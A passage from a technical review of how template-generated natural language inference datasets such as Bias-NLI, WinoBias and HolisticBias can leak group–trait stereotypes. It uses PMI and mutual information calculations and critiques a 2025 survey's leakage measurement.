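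Across sentences, "men" in the premise was again associated with physical work, and "workers" and "soldiers" were significant in neutral hypotheses for all three models. Proebsting and Poliak point out some exceptions, in which Llama and Mistral linked "woman" to "scientist" and GPT-4 linked it to "businesswoman". None of these passed the significance test, and "businesswoman" already implies a woman. In contradiction hypotheses, the models sometimes changed the gender of the person, so "women" in the premise was associated with "men", "suits" and "football". These words may also reflect a stereotype, since the models could have contradicted a sentence about women in many ways without describing a man in a suit.

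The top words for race and age showed little sign of stereotyping. Words for old people were associated with synonyms such as "senior" under entailment and with "young" or "children" under contradiction, as the task requires. For most racial and ethnic groups, the top words were "is", "the" and "a". Proebsting and Poliak suggest this is partly because the models mentioned race in their hypotheses much less often than people did.

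The lists are also too sparse to show whether the models avoided racial stereotypes. For "Chinese" in the premise, Proebsting and Poliak print only two of a possible five words for GPT-4 under entailment, "are" and "is". Presumably no other word reached the minimum count of three. PMI normally favours rare words, but with so little data the threshold removes nearly all of them and leaves only the most common words in English. GPT-4 wrote about swimming in a third of its contradictions, so the presence of "pool" and "swimming" in the list for "Indian" under contradiction need not reflect a stereotype.

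Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and did not test whether training on these hypotheses makes a model more biased. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) is an earlier paper on the same kind of data and does not independently check the stereotypes. Nobody appears to have repeated the PMI analysis with newer models. This is a serious gap because the three models are more than three years old, and the repetition that dominates their hypotheses may be largely a weakness of models from that period.

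Some newer datasets do report hypothesis-only results. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures, tested two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models on the hypotheses alone. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 21 and 29 percent, compared with 77 to 88 percent with the premises included. *SEA-NLI* takes the low scores, below the 33 percent expected from guessing, as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. That would be convincing if the models had first been trained on hypotheses from the same dataset. If they were only prompted, they may have scored low because they answered "neutral" whenever the premise was missing. With three equally common labels, a model that always answered "neutral" would have an average F1 of about 17 percent, even if a single word in each hypothesis revealed the label.

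## How generation choices create or cancel word associations

A fully crossed design rules out associations between group words and trait words, whatever the words are. Several ordinary generation choices can break the crossing.

### Why a fully crossed design has a PMI of zero

Suppose a generator has G group words and T trait words, and writes k sentence pairs for each combination. The dataset then has N = kGT pairs. Each group word g occurs in kT of them, each trait word t occurs in kG, and the two occur together in k:

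- P(g) = kT / kGT = 1/G
- P(t) = kG / kGT = 1/T
- P(g, t) = k / kGT = 1/GT = P(g) × P(t)

The ratio inside the PMI formula is therefore 1 for every pair, so every PMI is 0, and so is their average, the MI. This holds even when the two lists have different lengths. The nationality set of Bias-NLI, for example, combines 32 nationalities with 26 adjectives. Each combination appears in 27 × 95 = 2,565 sentence pairs, so each PMI is log₂ [(1/832) / (1/32 × 1/26)] = log₂ 1 = 0.

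PMI is zero whenever the count for each combination is the product of one number for the group word and one for the trait word, because the joint probability then equals the product of the two words' separate probabilities. The counts don't have to be equal, so the repeated "terrible" in the Bias-NLI list leaves PMI at zero. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) relies on the same property. It pairs each premise with two hypotheses, "This text talks about a female occupation" and its male counterpart, which is enough to make PMI zero. The paper also equalises the number of premises across its 38 occupations, which gives each occupation the same weight in the average score.

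It follows that a designer can safely add, remove or repeat a whole word. The trouble starts with changes to individual combinations.

### Choices that break the crossing

An invented dataset crosses "woman" and "man" with "nurse" and "engineer", with 250 rows for each of the four pairs. Template sentences often sound strange, so a reviewer deletes 100 rows about male nurses and 100 about female engineers. The stereotypical pairs still have 250 rows each, but the other two now have 150. Each word still occurs in half of the 800 remaining rows, so the single-word counts are still balanced. But the PMI is now log₂(0.3125 / 0.25) = 0.32 bits for the stereotypical pairs and −0.42 bits for the others.

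An automatic filter can also create word associations. Many filters use perplexity, a score that rises as a language model gives a text lower probability. In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) put nearly 600 descriptions of people into identical sentence frames to build a dataset called HolisticBias. In the frame "I love ...", the older language model GPT-2 gave low perplexity to sentences about people "in the military" and high perplexity to sentences about "asylum-seeking" people. A perplexity cutoff would therefore delete sentences about asylum seekers before sentences about soldiers.

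Deleting all the rows about asylum seekers would leave PMI at zero, since it removes the word entirely. A perplexity cutoff usually removes only some of a word's rows, which can create an association even if the filter's language model has no stereotype. Suppose perplexity depends only on how rare each word is, and the cutoff removes a row only when both words are rare. If a grid pairs "Uzbekistani" and "Canadian" with "humorless" and "rude", and "Uzbekistani" and "humorless" are the rare words, the filter deletes only the rows that combine those two. Every remaining "Uzbekistani" row then contains "rude", and the PMI between those two words is 0.58 bits.

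Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who measured leakage in Bias-NLI in their survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, warn that evaluations with perplexity filters inherit the language model's differences between groups. They base this on Reddit comments, whose content also differs between groups, so the HolisticBias sentences are cleaner evidence. A designer can often repair a sentence instead of deleting it. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) checked their template sentences by hand and changed "she" to "her" where a frame needed it.

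Rules about which fillers may combine have similar effects, but only if they restrict which group words appear with which trait words. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) presents Winogender, a test of which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Each of its 60 occupations is paired with a second person. *WinoPron* (2024), a revision of the test, gives the example of an accountant and a taxpayer. If no other occupation is paired with the taxpayer, that pair has a PMI of log₂ 60 = 5.9 bits. This is harmless in a test of gender because every occupation still occurs four times with each of "he", "she" and "they".

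Bias-NLI could easily have had a harmful rule of this kind. If Dev and colleagues had kept "nun" in their list of occupations and paired it only with "woman", "girl" and "lady", the PMI of woman–nun would have been almost exactly 1 bit. Rules can also associate words indirectly, through a third slot. The premise and hypothesis in Bias-NLI share a verb, so a rule linking occupations to verbs and another linking gendered words to verbs could together link occupations to gender.

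Randomly sampling rows from a full crossing creates word associations by chance. For independent words, the G² statistic averages about (G − 1)(T − 1), and G² is 2N times the MI in nats, so a random sample of N rows has an expected MI of roughly (G − 1)(T − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits. For G = 32 nationalities and T = 26 adjectives, that is 0.006 bits with 100,000 rows but about 0.3 bits with 2,000. The smaller sample averages only 2.4 rows per combination, so around 75 of the 832 combinations would be missing, and one that happened to get five rows would have a PMI of about 1 bit.

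A designer who wants a smaller dataset can avoid this by dropping whole verb–object phrases and keeping every combination of group and trait. Dawkins and colleagues describe a reduced gender set with 66 pairs per occupation. That equals six gendered words times eleven phrases, so the set may well be fully crossed.

Deliberate selection can bias a test's average score in a way that PMI does not detect. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) cut the HolisticBias list to 118 descriptors for translation into other languages. It chose 44 because a translation system had produced the most toxic output for them, 45 because their translations were not robust, and 29 at random. Choosing whole words and using them in the same three templates creates no association between descriptor and template. But three quarters of the words were chosen because a system handled them badly, so an average over the subset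 will tend to overstate how badly such systems do in general.

Selecting individual rows by a model's mistakes can copy the model's stereotype into the dataset, which would show up in PMI. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of the stereotypical rows in the invented dataset wrong and 30 percent of the others, and the designer keeps only the mistakes as a "hard" test. The counts become 150 and 75, and the PMI values become 0.42 and −0.58 bits.

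Including only known stereotypes has a much larger effect. If four groups each appear only with their own stereotype, each group-trait pair has a PMI of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the highest possible value with four equally common traits. A common remedy is to write each sentence twice, once about the stereotyped group and once about a contrasting group. CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, uses this format. This lets researchers compare a model's responses to the two sentences, but it doesn't necessarily lower the PMI. If all four traits also appear with one shared contrasting group, that group has a PMI of 0 with each trait, but the stereotyped groups stay at 2 bits because they still never appear with each other's traits.

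Zhang and colleagues found high PMI values in two datasets of this type, with 3.89 for "Asian" and "poverty" in CrowS-Pairs and 4.00 for "Muslim" and "passive" in StereoSet. StereoSet's crowdworkers wrote a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless continuation for each context, and the survey counted words in all of them. The second result is therefore hard to interpret as a stereotype, since "passive" may come from a continuation written to contradict a stereotype about aggression. There were also only four co-occurrences of religious and sentiment words, compared with 438 for gender, and PMI exaggerates associations between rare pairs.

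PMI can also be zero in a dataset that contains only stereotypes. In one pair of templates that Sun and colleagues built around the male-occupation cue, the premise always gives someone a male-dominated occupation and the hypothesis always starts with "He". Since "he" occurs in every item, P(he) is 1 and P(he, t) equals P(t), so the PMI between "he" and each occupation is 0. PMI cannot detect the stereotype here because it depends on a contrast between groups, and these templates cover only one group.

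A designer can also give a language model a frame that contains the group word and have it fill in the trait. The joint probability is then P(g) × P(t | g), and the PMI simplifies to log₂ [P(t | g) / P(t)], which compares how often the model produces the trait for that group with how often it does so overall. If it writes "nurse" in 30 percent of the sentences about women and 10 percent of those about men, with equal numbers of each, the PMI is 0.58 bits for woman–nurse and −1 bit for man–nurse. Testing the same model on this dataset would be partly circular. The designer can avoid this by using the model only to suggest words. Smith and colleagues found some of their descriptors by looking up neighbouring words in a set of embeddings, then combined the finished list with every noun and template, so the source of the words did not affect the pairing.

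### When a pair predicts the label but no word does

A generator can keep the crossing intact and still introduce a stereotype through the labels, as in the earlier example where every woman–nurse pair was an entailment. The link need not be so strict. In the following dataset, each of the four pairs has 250 rows:

| Pair | Entailment | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman–nurse | 200 | 50 | 250 |
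| man–engineer | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| woman–engineer | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| man–nurse | 50 | 200 | 250 |

Again the PMI of every pair is zero, and each word occurs in 250 entailments and 250 neutral items, so no single word predicts the label. But guessing "entailment" for the stereotypical pairs and "neutral" for the others is right 80 percent of the time. Knowing the pair reduces the uncertainty about the label by 0.28 bits, from 1 bit to 0.72.

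The labels in such a dataset can all be correct. A generator might have one frame for entailment, in which the premise states the person's gender, and another for neutral items, in which it doesn't. These counts result if the designer fills the first frame mostly with stereotypical pairs and the second mostly with non-stereotypical ones. When PMI is computed separately for each label, stereotypical pairs score 0.68 bits among the entailments and non-stereotypical pairs score −1.32 bits. The values are reversed among the neutral items.

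Checking single words for correlation with labels is common, and some researchers treat it as the main safeguard. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in complex language tasks any correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious, and offers a statistical test to find them. *Jamp* (2023), which presents a template-generated Japanese NLI dataset about time, used this kind of test during generation and changed words and templates until most of the correlations were gone. The dataset in the table would pass a single-word test of this kind.

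Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, use four phrases to argue that balancing individual words is not enough. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a model can still label every phrase correctly by memorising the pairs, and will then fail on "not very good". They conclude that designers would have to balance combinations of words too, but show that a dataset balanced for every combination contains nothing to learn.

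The dilemma is milder for social bias. Balancing every premise word against every hypothesis word would destroy useful evidence, such as the link between "bagel" and "something" in an entailment, but a designer only has to balance group–trait pairs. These pairs should not affect the label unless they are linked by definition, as "nun" and "woman" are. Schwartz and Stanovsky also defend some correlations as sensible defaults when context is incomplete, but that defence is weak here because NLI already has a label for incomplete information.

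Models learn such links. Anantaprayoon and colleagues planted them in the training data for the experiment described earlier. The share of stereotypical labels correlated almost perfectly with the models' bias scores in English, as it did in Japanese (1.000) and Chinese (0.997). The training sets had 30,000 examples but used only ten occupations of each type, which made the pattern unusually easy to learn. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that this may not reflect real training data.

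### Three template datasets compared

Zhang and colleagues apply PMI to several published template datasets, three of which illustrate quite different outcomes.

The Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC), which Kiritchenko and Mohammad built to test sentiment analysis, is fully crossed. Its 8,640 sentences come from eleven templates, seven of which contain an emotion word. Each of those seven combines 60 names and phrases for people ("Latoya", "my son") with 20 emotion words to produce 1,200 sentences. Four of the seven use words for feelings, such as "angry", and three use words for situations, such as "annoying", so each person appears four times with "angry" and three times with "annoying". Zhang and colleagues infer from the design that the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is about zero. For the words that fill the person and emotion slots, it is exactly zero because these counts are the same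 for every person.

A program that scans the finished sentences could still raise a false alarm. "Herself" occurs in only one template ("... found herself in an annoying situation"), so among the sentences with emotion words it has a PMI of 1.22 bits with "annoying". "Himself" has the same PMI. Only comparing the two values shows that the association comes from the template's wording and doesn't distinguish women from men.

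WinoBias expresses stereotypes through sentence structure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in a paper also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, paired up 40 occupations in 3,160 sentences and wrote each sentence with both a male and a female pronoun. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, and this doesn't change if "she" replaces "he". Both versions contain the same two occupations, so pronouns and occupations have a PMI of zero. But the "he" version belongs to the half of the dataset in which the right answer fits the stereotype, and the "she" version belongs to the half in which the right answer contradicts it.

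To capture this, Zhang and colleagues propose counting a pronoun only with the noun it refers to. They describe the resulting PMI as positive for stereotypical pairs and negative for the others, averaging zero over the corpus. But the two halves should cancel for each pair, because the physician is "he" in one half exactly as often as "she" in the other. The pattern appears only if the halves are counted separately. "He" and "physician" then have a PMI of 1 bit in the stereotypical half, while "he" never refers to the physician in the other half. WinoBias is a published counterpart of the invented dataset with the uneven labels, since a system has to answer which noun the pronoun refers to.

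HolisticBias combines 594 descriptors with 30 nouns and 26 templates to make sentences such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother." Zhang and colleagues looked for group and trait words within five tokens of each other and found no statistically valid pairs, because most of the sentences name a group and contain no trait. HolisticBias therefore gives no result, whereas the EEC's result is zero because its thousands of pairs are evenly spread.

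The result also depends on the word lists. HolisticBias has descriptors such as "with a PhD" and "working-class", and nouns such as "woman" and "brother". An auditor who counted the nouns as groups and the descriptors as traits would have plenty of pairs to measure, and their PMI values would be close to zero, though they might not all be exactly zero. Smith and colleagues say that the dataset contains every combination, which would make 463,320 sentences, but they list 459,758.

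### Associations in the dataset and in the model

A bias test is meant to reveal associations that a model learned in training, mostly from pretraining text. These are separate from associations in the test's own word counts. When a model is given each item separately, the number of times "woman" and "nurse" occur together in the rest of the test can't affect its answer to that item, but uneven counts can change the averages across items.

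Suppose a model answers "neutral" to 60 percent of items about nurses and 40 percent of items about engineers, whatever the gender in the hypothesis. In a crossed test, it answers "neutral" to 50 percent of items for women and 50 percent for men. In a test with 400 rows for each stereotypical pair and 100 for each of the others, the rates are 56 percent for women and 44 percent for men. The difference between occupations and the uneven row counts produce this 12-point gap, which could be mistaken for gender bias. With other numbers, the same unevenness could hide a real bias.

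Crossing the words rules out this explanation, and so does comparing sentences that differ only in the group word. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did both. For instance, they compared the scores for "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "my dad". Of 46 systems that rated anger intensity, 21 gave significantly higher scores to the sentences about women and 13 to those about men. The differences were small, mostly around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but uneven pairing can't have caused them.

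Results on Winogender suggest that such associations may come partly from the text statistics that systems use. Winogender pairs "manager" equally often with each pronoun, yet none of the three systems that Rudinger and colleagues tested ever took a female pronoun to refer to the manager. Women made up 38.5 percent of managers in US employment statistics of the time, but only 5.18 percent of mentions of managers were female in the web news word counts that all three systems used. The systems' gender preferences across occupations also correlated with these counts, at 0.87 for the oldest system and 0.35 for the newest.

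Zhao and colleagues changed the training corpus and word embeddings of a neural system. In the original corpus, more than 80 percent of the people referred to by gendered pronouns were male. On the harder WinoBias sentences, the system scored 26.6 points higher when the right answer fitted the stereotype. Replacing names with neutral codes reduced this gap to 21.3 points. Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training corpus reduced it to 5.9. Using embeddings with less gender bias instead of the swapped copy reduced it to 7.9, and using both reduced it to 1.1. WinoBias stayed the same throughout, so the reductions must have come from the changes to the system, which means the training corpus and the pretrained embeddings had both contributed to the gap.

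Even in a crossed test, a difference between groups may reflect how rare a word is rather than a stereotype. HolisticBias includes a few invented words, such as "blicket", as descriptions of people. Smith and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave sentences with these words much higher perplexity than sentences with real descriptors, although the invented words carry no stereotypes. A model may likewise treat "Uzbekistani" differently from "French" partly because "Uzbekistani" appeared less often in its training data, and pairing both with the same adjectives doesn't control for that.

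## The 2025 measurement of stereotype leakage in Bias NLI

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues applied four measures of dataset bias to popular fairness datasets. One measure, which they call stereotype leakage, is the PMI and MI between group words and trait words. They report an MI of 0.3288 for a dataset they call Bias NLI and conclude that it contains systematic stereotypes, particularly in the hypotheses. They advise people who build NLI data from templates to consider "lexical correlation audits as part of the generation pipeline".

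The advice is sensible, but the measurement only weakly supports it. Almost none of the words in the reported pairs are on the word lists for Dev and colleagues' Bias-NLI, and the number probably comes from SNLI, which people wrote by hand.

### How Zhang and colleagues counted

The 2025 measurement used two fixed vocabularies. The group words cover gender, race, religion, age and disability, and the trait words cover occupation, personality, behaviour and social status. It counted how often each group word and trait word appeared together within a five-token window that slid along each sentence. It then smoothed the counts and computed pointwise mutual information (PMI) for each pair and mutual information (MI) for the whole corpus.

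The pairs with the highest PMI include jewish–rich, black–unsuccessful, him–aggressive, african–poverty, him–shy, women–shy, young–confident and old–mean. Two others, european–kind and adult–confident, are flattering, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these reflect privilege or expectations about how people should behave.

Such a search can find a pair like african–poverty only because both words are already on its fixed lists, and it would miss a stereotype that used unlisted words. The categories are the same as those the survey used for CrowS-Pairs, where that pair also made the top ten. The search also matches words without regard to their meaning. "Kind" may be a noun, "mean" may be a verb, and in a photo caption "black" may well describe a shirt. Such matches can easily end up in the results. The survey's top ten for StereoSet includes the pair teacher–teacher, with a PMI of 3.08.

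How Zhang and colleagues turn counts into probabilities matters more. Their formula divides by the number of group–trait co-occurrences instead of the number of items, so it ignores every sentence without such a pair. If group words and trait words co-occurred only twice in a corpus of a million sentences, once as jewish–rich and once as european–kind, the MI before smoothing would be 1 bit. So 0.3288 measures how unevenly the words pair up when they co-occur, but not how often they co-occur.

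### What 0.3288 can be compared with

The 0.3288 figure has no stated unit. It could be in bits or in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If it is in nats, it equals 0.47 bits. The survey uses both units for other datasets.

The leakage paragraph in the survey's section on TrustGPT, a set of prompts about social norms, is about BiasNLI rather than TrustGPT. It gives an MI of 0.23 nats, also with a five-token window. Since 0.3288 bits is 0.228 nats, the two figures are probably the same result in different units, which would mean the 0.3288 figure is in bits.

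However, the second passage has different pairs, including him–unattractive, girls–submissive and teen–insecure. Its top ten covers only pairs that occurred at least four times, whereas the first passage has no stated minimum. If this cutoff explains the difference, jewish–rich and the other headline pairs may have occurred three times or fewer. Zhang and colleagues point out that PMI inflates rare pairs when they discuss BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia, where eight of the ten top pairs occurred no more than four times. They don't give such counts alongside the headline pairs for Bias NLI.

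The survey reports MI for several other datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | MI as reported | MI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | Comments and phrases from Reddit | 1.02 bits | 1.02 |
| BOLD | Sentence openings from Wikipedia | 0.983 bits | 0.98 |
| UnQover | Template questions with deliberately stereotyped traits | 0.48 nats | 0.69 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Sentence pairs by crowdworkers | 0.441 bits | 0.44 |
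| Bias NLI | Disputed | 0.3288, no unit | 0.33 or 0.47 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Sentence openings from web text | 0.044 bits | 0.04 |
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | Fully crossed templates | 0.02 nats | 0.03 |

RedditBias scores about three times as high as Bias NLI, but it is a poor basis for comparison because its creators searched Reddit for phrases that join a group word to a negative attribute, which almost guarantees a strong association. The figure for CrowS-Pairs is an average over types of group and trait, and the survey's section on BOLD puts CrowS-Pairs at about 2.1 bits. The vocabularies also differ between datasets. For RealToxicityPrompts, for example, Zhang and colleagues used single-word insults as the traits. The order of the table is therefore only a rough guide to which datasets contain the most stereotypes.

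The Equity Evaluation Corpus is more useful because it is fully crossed, so its MI should be zero. The survey measured 0.02 nats (about 0.029 bits), its closest estimate of what a dataset without leakage would score. Bias NLI's 0.3288 bits is about eleven times as much, which counts in the survey's favour. But the Equity Evaluation Corpus has only 8,640 sentences and its traits are emotions, so it can't show what the same method would find by chance in a large corpus with other word lists.

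Zhang and colleagues call 0.3288 a "moderate degree" of dependency without saying what would count as low or high. The invented table of nurses and engineers had an MI of 0.28 bits, which was enough to guess the gendered word correctly 80 percent of the time. With longer word lists, the same MI removes a much smaller share of the uncertainty. For BOLD, the survey used 58 group words and 178 trait words. If the 178 traits are equally common, there are 7.5 bits of uncertainty about which one appears, and an MI of 0.33 bits removes a little over 4 percent of it.

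Longer lists also raise the MI expected by chance. With lists of that length and roughly equally common words, unrelated words would produce an MI of about 0.33 bits in a sample of around 22,000 co-occurrences. Smoothing and a larger sample would each lower this figure. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many co-occurrences they found in Bias NLI, nor do they compare the MI with shuffled data or test any pair for significance. Some of the 0.3288 may be noise, and the published figures don't show how much.

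### Which corpus the number describes

Judging by its name, the measured corpus is probably the one Dev and colleagues generated. *fair llm benchmark*, a published collection of links to bias datasets, uses "Bias NLI" for that dataset and links to their code. Part of the survey's description also fits, since it mentions template-generated corpora with more than five million examples, and the three sets by Dev and colleagues total at least 5.27 million.

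But Zhang and colleagues define Bias NLI as a collection of datasets and methods, some of which use templates while others analyse existing corpora such as SNLI. They never state which member of the collection they searched for stereotypes. Several details in their analysis don't fit the dataset of Dev and colleagues:

| | Bias NLI in the survey | Bias-NLI of Dev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gender balance | 78.1% male, 21.9% female | Three male and three female words, used equally |
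| Items with a detectable gender | 76.2% | Every item in the gender set |
| Labels | Three hypotheses per premise, one for each label | Always neutral |
| Which group an item is about | Keyword matching has to guess | The program chooses the group word |
| Reported group and trait words | Within five tokens in one sentence | Mostly in separate sentences |

Zhang and colleagues say they computed the gender balance on SNLI, which explains the first two rows. They combined its training, development and test data, 570,152 pairs, and searched for words such as "he", "woman" and "father". They warn that "BiasNLI" offers weaker evidence about how models treat text about women. That may be true of SNLI, but not of a gender set that uses "lady" exactly as often as "gentleman".

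The row on labels matches neither corpus. SNLI has hypotheses for all three labels, but crowdworkers wrote them. The survey says that templates generated the hypotheses and determined the labels. Zhang and colleagues either had a third dataset in mind or merged two descriptions.

The reported words are the best evidence about the MI. The ten pairs named with the 0.3288 result contain seventeen different words, and only "adult" is on the lists that Dev and colleagues printed. The lists include "jew" but not "jewish", and "woman" but not "women". Of the ten words in the second set of pairs (him–unattractive, girls–submissive, teen–insecure, trans–judge and old–maid), only "judge" is on the printed lists.

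Some of the published examples depart from those lists, so the lists are an imperfect record of the data. But a different list couldn't explain "him", which fits neither the subject slot nor the object slot. "Poverty" would be nearly as strange, because it would have to be the subject of a verb like "eat" or follow the word "a".

The window is also a problem, because a search within each sentence misses every pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word, and all three sets pair their groups and traits that way. Running the two sentences together wouldn't help, because the span from "accountant" to "man" in "The accountant ate a bagel The man" is six tokens long. If "window of size 5" meant five tokens on either side, and the program ignored punctuation, the window would just reach from one word to the other. Even then it would miss the pairs with adjectives and nationalities, whose words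 are one token further apart, and the published design crosses occupations with gendered words anyway.

A search within sentences would still find gendered words near occupations in the gender set, because the object of a sentence can also be a person. In "The woman spoke to a judge", "woman" and "judge" span five tokens, so they fit in the window. The same sentence exists for all six gendered words, so it doesn't associate judges with any particular gender.

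Still, the MI of the gender set can be above zero if one calculation pools gender and age. "Man" can share a sentence with the sixteen occupations that also serve as objects, but never with "accountant". "Teenager", as an object, can share a premise with any of the 164 occupations. If the vocabularies contained all of those occupations, the six gendered words, and "adult", "senior" and "teenager", and the same verbs took all of the people as objects, the MI would be about 0.5 bits even without any stereotypes. So an MI of 0.3288 doesn't by itself rule out the dataset of Dev and colleagues, though the words rule it out, or very nearly do.

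SNLI is the most likely candidate, though this is an inference. It is the only corpus that Zhang and colleagues name in their analysis of Bias NLI, it contains ordinary English in which "him" and "poverty" can occur, and it does not record which group an item is about. Zhang and colleagues say they have released all their data, code and results, so the quickest way to check would be to see which file their script reads.

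### What the result would mean for SNLI

If the corpus was SNLI, the survey found associations in text that people wrote. That is plausible, since Rudinger and colleagues found such associations in SNLI in 2017, but the two results are not interchangeable. Rudinger and colleagues counted words that occurred together across the premise and the hypothesis, while the survey used a window within one sentence, which also picks up associations in the original photo captions.

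Zhang and colleagues say that many of the associations occur in the hypotheses, and they treat this as the main danger because models often rely on surface cues there. But they don't give separate figures for premises and hypotheses. Those figures would matter for SNLI, where the same caption usually serves as the premise for three items. Unless the program removed repeats, a group word and a trait word in one caption would be counted three times, so two such captions would be enough to pass the minimum of four. The survey also doesn't break the pairs down by label, so it can't show whether any of these associations would help a model guess an answer.

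The finding is still relevant to template tests because Dev and colleagues trained their models on SNLI. If jewish–rich is a real association in SNLI, a model could learn it there and show it even on perfectly balanced templates. The leak would then be in the training data, and auditing the template generator would not find it.

### The case for an audit

The recommendation holds even without the 0.3288 figure. Deleting strange sentences, filtering by perplexity or drawing a small random sample can each create correlations between groups and traits in a dataset that originally paired every group with every trait. Designers can detect this only by counting the finished sentences. The survey also shows that the standard is achievable, since Winogender meets it with a PMI of zero.

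Even the dataset of Dev and colleagues would benefit from a table of counts from the released file, given the mismatches between its stated totals and its printed examples. The table would show whether the program did what the paper describes. In the passage under TrustGPT, Zhang and colleagues also recommend matched pairs as a safeguard. The dataset of Dev and colleagues already has these, but only a count would show whether later filtering had removed one member of a pair.

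The survey's example could mislead readers about how to count co-occurrences. If a faulty generator put "nurse" in the premise only when the hypothesis was about a woman, a five-token window inside each sentence would miss the correlation, so the audit's counts have to span both sentences.

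## Whether word choice in the templates changes the bias score

Uneven pairings in a test set give some word combinations more weight in the average, so a model's score can change even though its answers don't. In training data, they can teach a model to associate the paired words. In most published experiments on template tests, researchers reworded the templates but kept the pairings the same, and still saw large changes in the scores. Comparing the effect of leakage with those changes gives a sense of how much it matters.

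### What uneven pairings do to an average

Anyone who has a model's answers can calculate the effect of uneven pairing in a test set without a new experiment. Let s(g, t) be the share of neutral answers for group word g and trait word t. The overall score is then:

Score = Σ P(g, t) × s(g, t)

Leakage changes only the weights P(g, t). The invented table has 400 pairs in each stereotypical cell and 100 in each of the others, so balancing the cells would mean moving 300 of the 1,000 pairs. The overall score can therefore differ from the balanced score by at most 0.3 times the difference between the highest and lowest s. If a model answers "neutral" to 30 percent of the stereotypical items and 50 percent of the others, the balanced score is 40 percent and the uneven score is 34 percent. The gap between two equally common groups can change by twice as much, so the same table could produce a 12-point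 gap between women and men.

The mutual information (MI) limits the size of this effect. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of items that would have to move is at most √(MI × ln 2 / 2), with MI in bits. For the table's 0.28 bits, the limit is 31 percent, close to the true 30. For 0.001 bits, it is below 2 percent, so leakage that weak can't change an overall score by more than two points, even if the model always gets one combination right and another wrong.

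Scores for single groups are more sensitive to word choice than the overall score. Dev and colleagues' GloVe model gave entailment a probability close to 1 when the premise contained "rude" and the hypothesis "Iraqi". That combination makes up one in 832 pairs of the nationality set, so doubling it would hardly affect the overall score. But it makes up one in 26 of the pairs about Iraqis. If the model's neutral probability for the other adjectives averaged 0.75, doubling the "rude" pairs would lower the Net Neutral score for Iraqis from 0.721 to 0.695.

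The balance of a test set also matters outside template data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) recalculated bias metrics for a test on people's biographies, using the original test set and versions that dropped or repeated examples. It concluded that the choice of data affects the measured bias.

### What a model learns from uneven pairings

The best evidence that models learn such links from inference data is still the experiment by Anantaprayoon and colleagues, who planted stereotypical labels in a training set and found that bias scores rose with them. Studies of other tasks support the same conclusion. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) measured how many biographies for each occupation used "she" or "her". In both tasks it examined, this imbalance in the fine-tuning data affected the final model's bias more than the pretrained model's bias did.

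That result is a correlation across occupations. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a more direct test, which swaps the gender of pronouns in pretraining documents that mention certain professions and then checks how the model resolves pronouns. Fine-tuning data can't be the whole explanation, because a pretrained model has gender associations before fine-tuning, and they don't always follow the traditional stereotype. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compared a base model with US labour statistics for 84 occupations. The model's outputs implied a higher share of women than the statistics show in nearly all of them.

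### Rewording the Bias-NLI template

Selvam and colleagues changed the gender set of Bias-NLI in ways that shouldn't affect a model's answers if it interprets the sentences correctly. In one version they negated both verbs ("The doctor did not buy a bagel"). In another they added a clause, such as "who came in the afternoon", after both subjects. The table shows the percentage of neutral answers from five models, including two versions of RoBERTa trained on different inference datasets.

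| Model | Original | Added clause | Negated verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 51.32 | 60.84 | 62.63 |
| ALBERT | 44.81 | 60.85 | 45.76 |
| ELMo-based model | 41.64 | 40.43 | 13.40 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on WANLI | 16.81 | 15.69 | 10.45 |
| RoBERTa-base, trained on SNLI | 15.25 | 30.26 | 20.04 |

The score counts correct answers, so a higher number means less measured bias. The largest change is under negation, where the ELMo-based model's score drops from 41.64 to 13.40. This is an increase in measured bias, although the paper's text calls it a drastic reduction.

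The rankings changed less than the scores. DistilRoBERTa and ALBERT stayed ahead of the other three models in every version. Among those three, the ELMo-based model did best except under negation, where the RoBERTa model trained on SNLI overtook it. That RoBERTa model came last on the original wording but overtook the other RoBERTa model after either change.

Patterns learned from ordinary inference data may explain part of this. "Not" is a cue for contradiction in SNLI, and negation puts it in every hypothesis. The published figures don't separate contradiction from entailment, so we can't tell whether this cue misled the ELMo-based model. Word overlap doesn't explain the effect of the added clauses. Adding "who came in the afternoon" to both sentences raises the overlap from four words in five to nine in ten, which should push models towards "entailment", yet three of the five models answered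 "neutral" more often.

Selvam and colleagues also tested the choice of occupations. They drew 100 random samples of about 16 of the 164 occupations and regenerated the dataset from each sample. The scores of ALBERT, DistilRoBERTa and the ELMo-based model overlapped considerably, so how these models rank could depend on the sample.

This is a fair warning about short word lists, but it overstates the uncertainty for the full list. The scores varied less when the samples contained 25 or 50 percent of the occupations. By the usual formula for sampling error, a list of 164 occupations has about a third of the error of a 16-word sample. The overlap also doesn't account for all the models being tested on the same occupations in each sample. If the same words are difficult for two models, their scores rise and fall together, and their order may rarely change.

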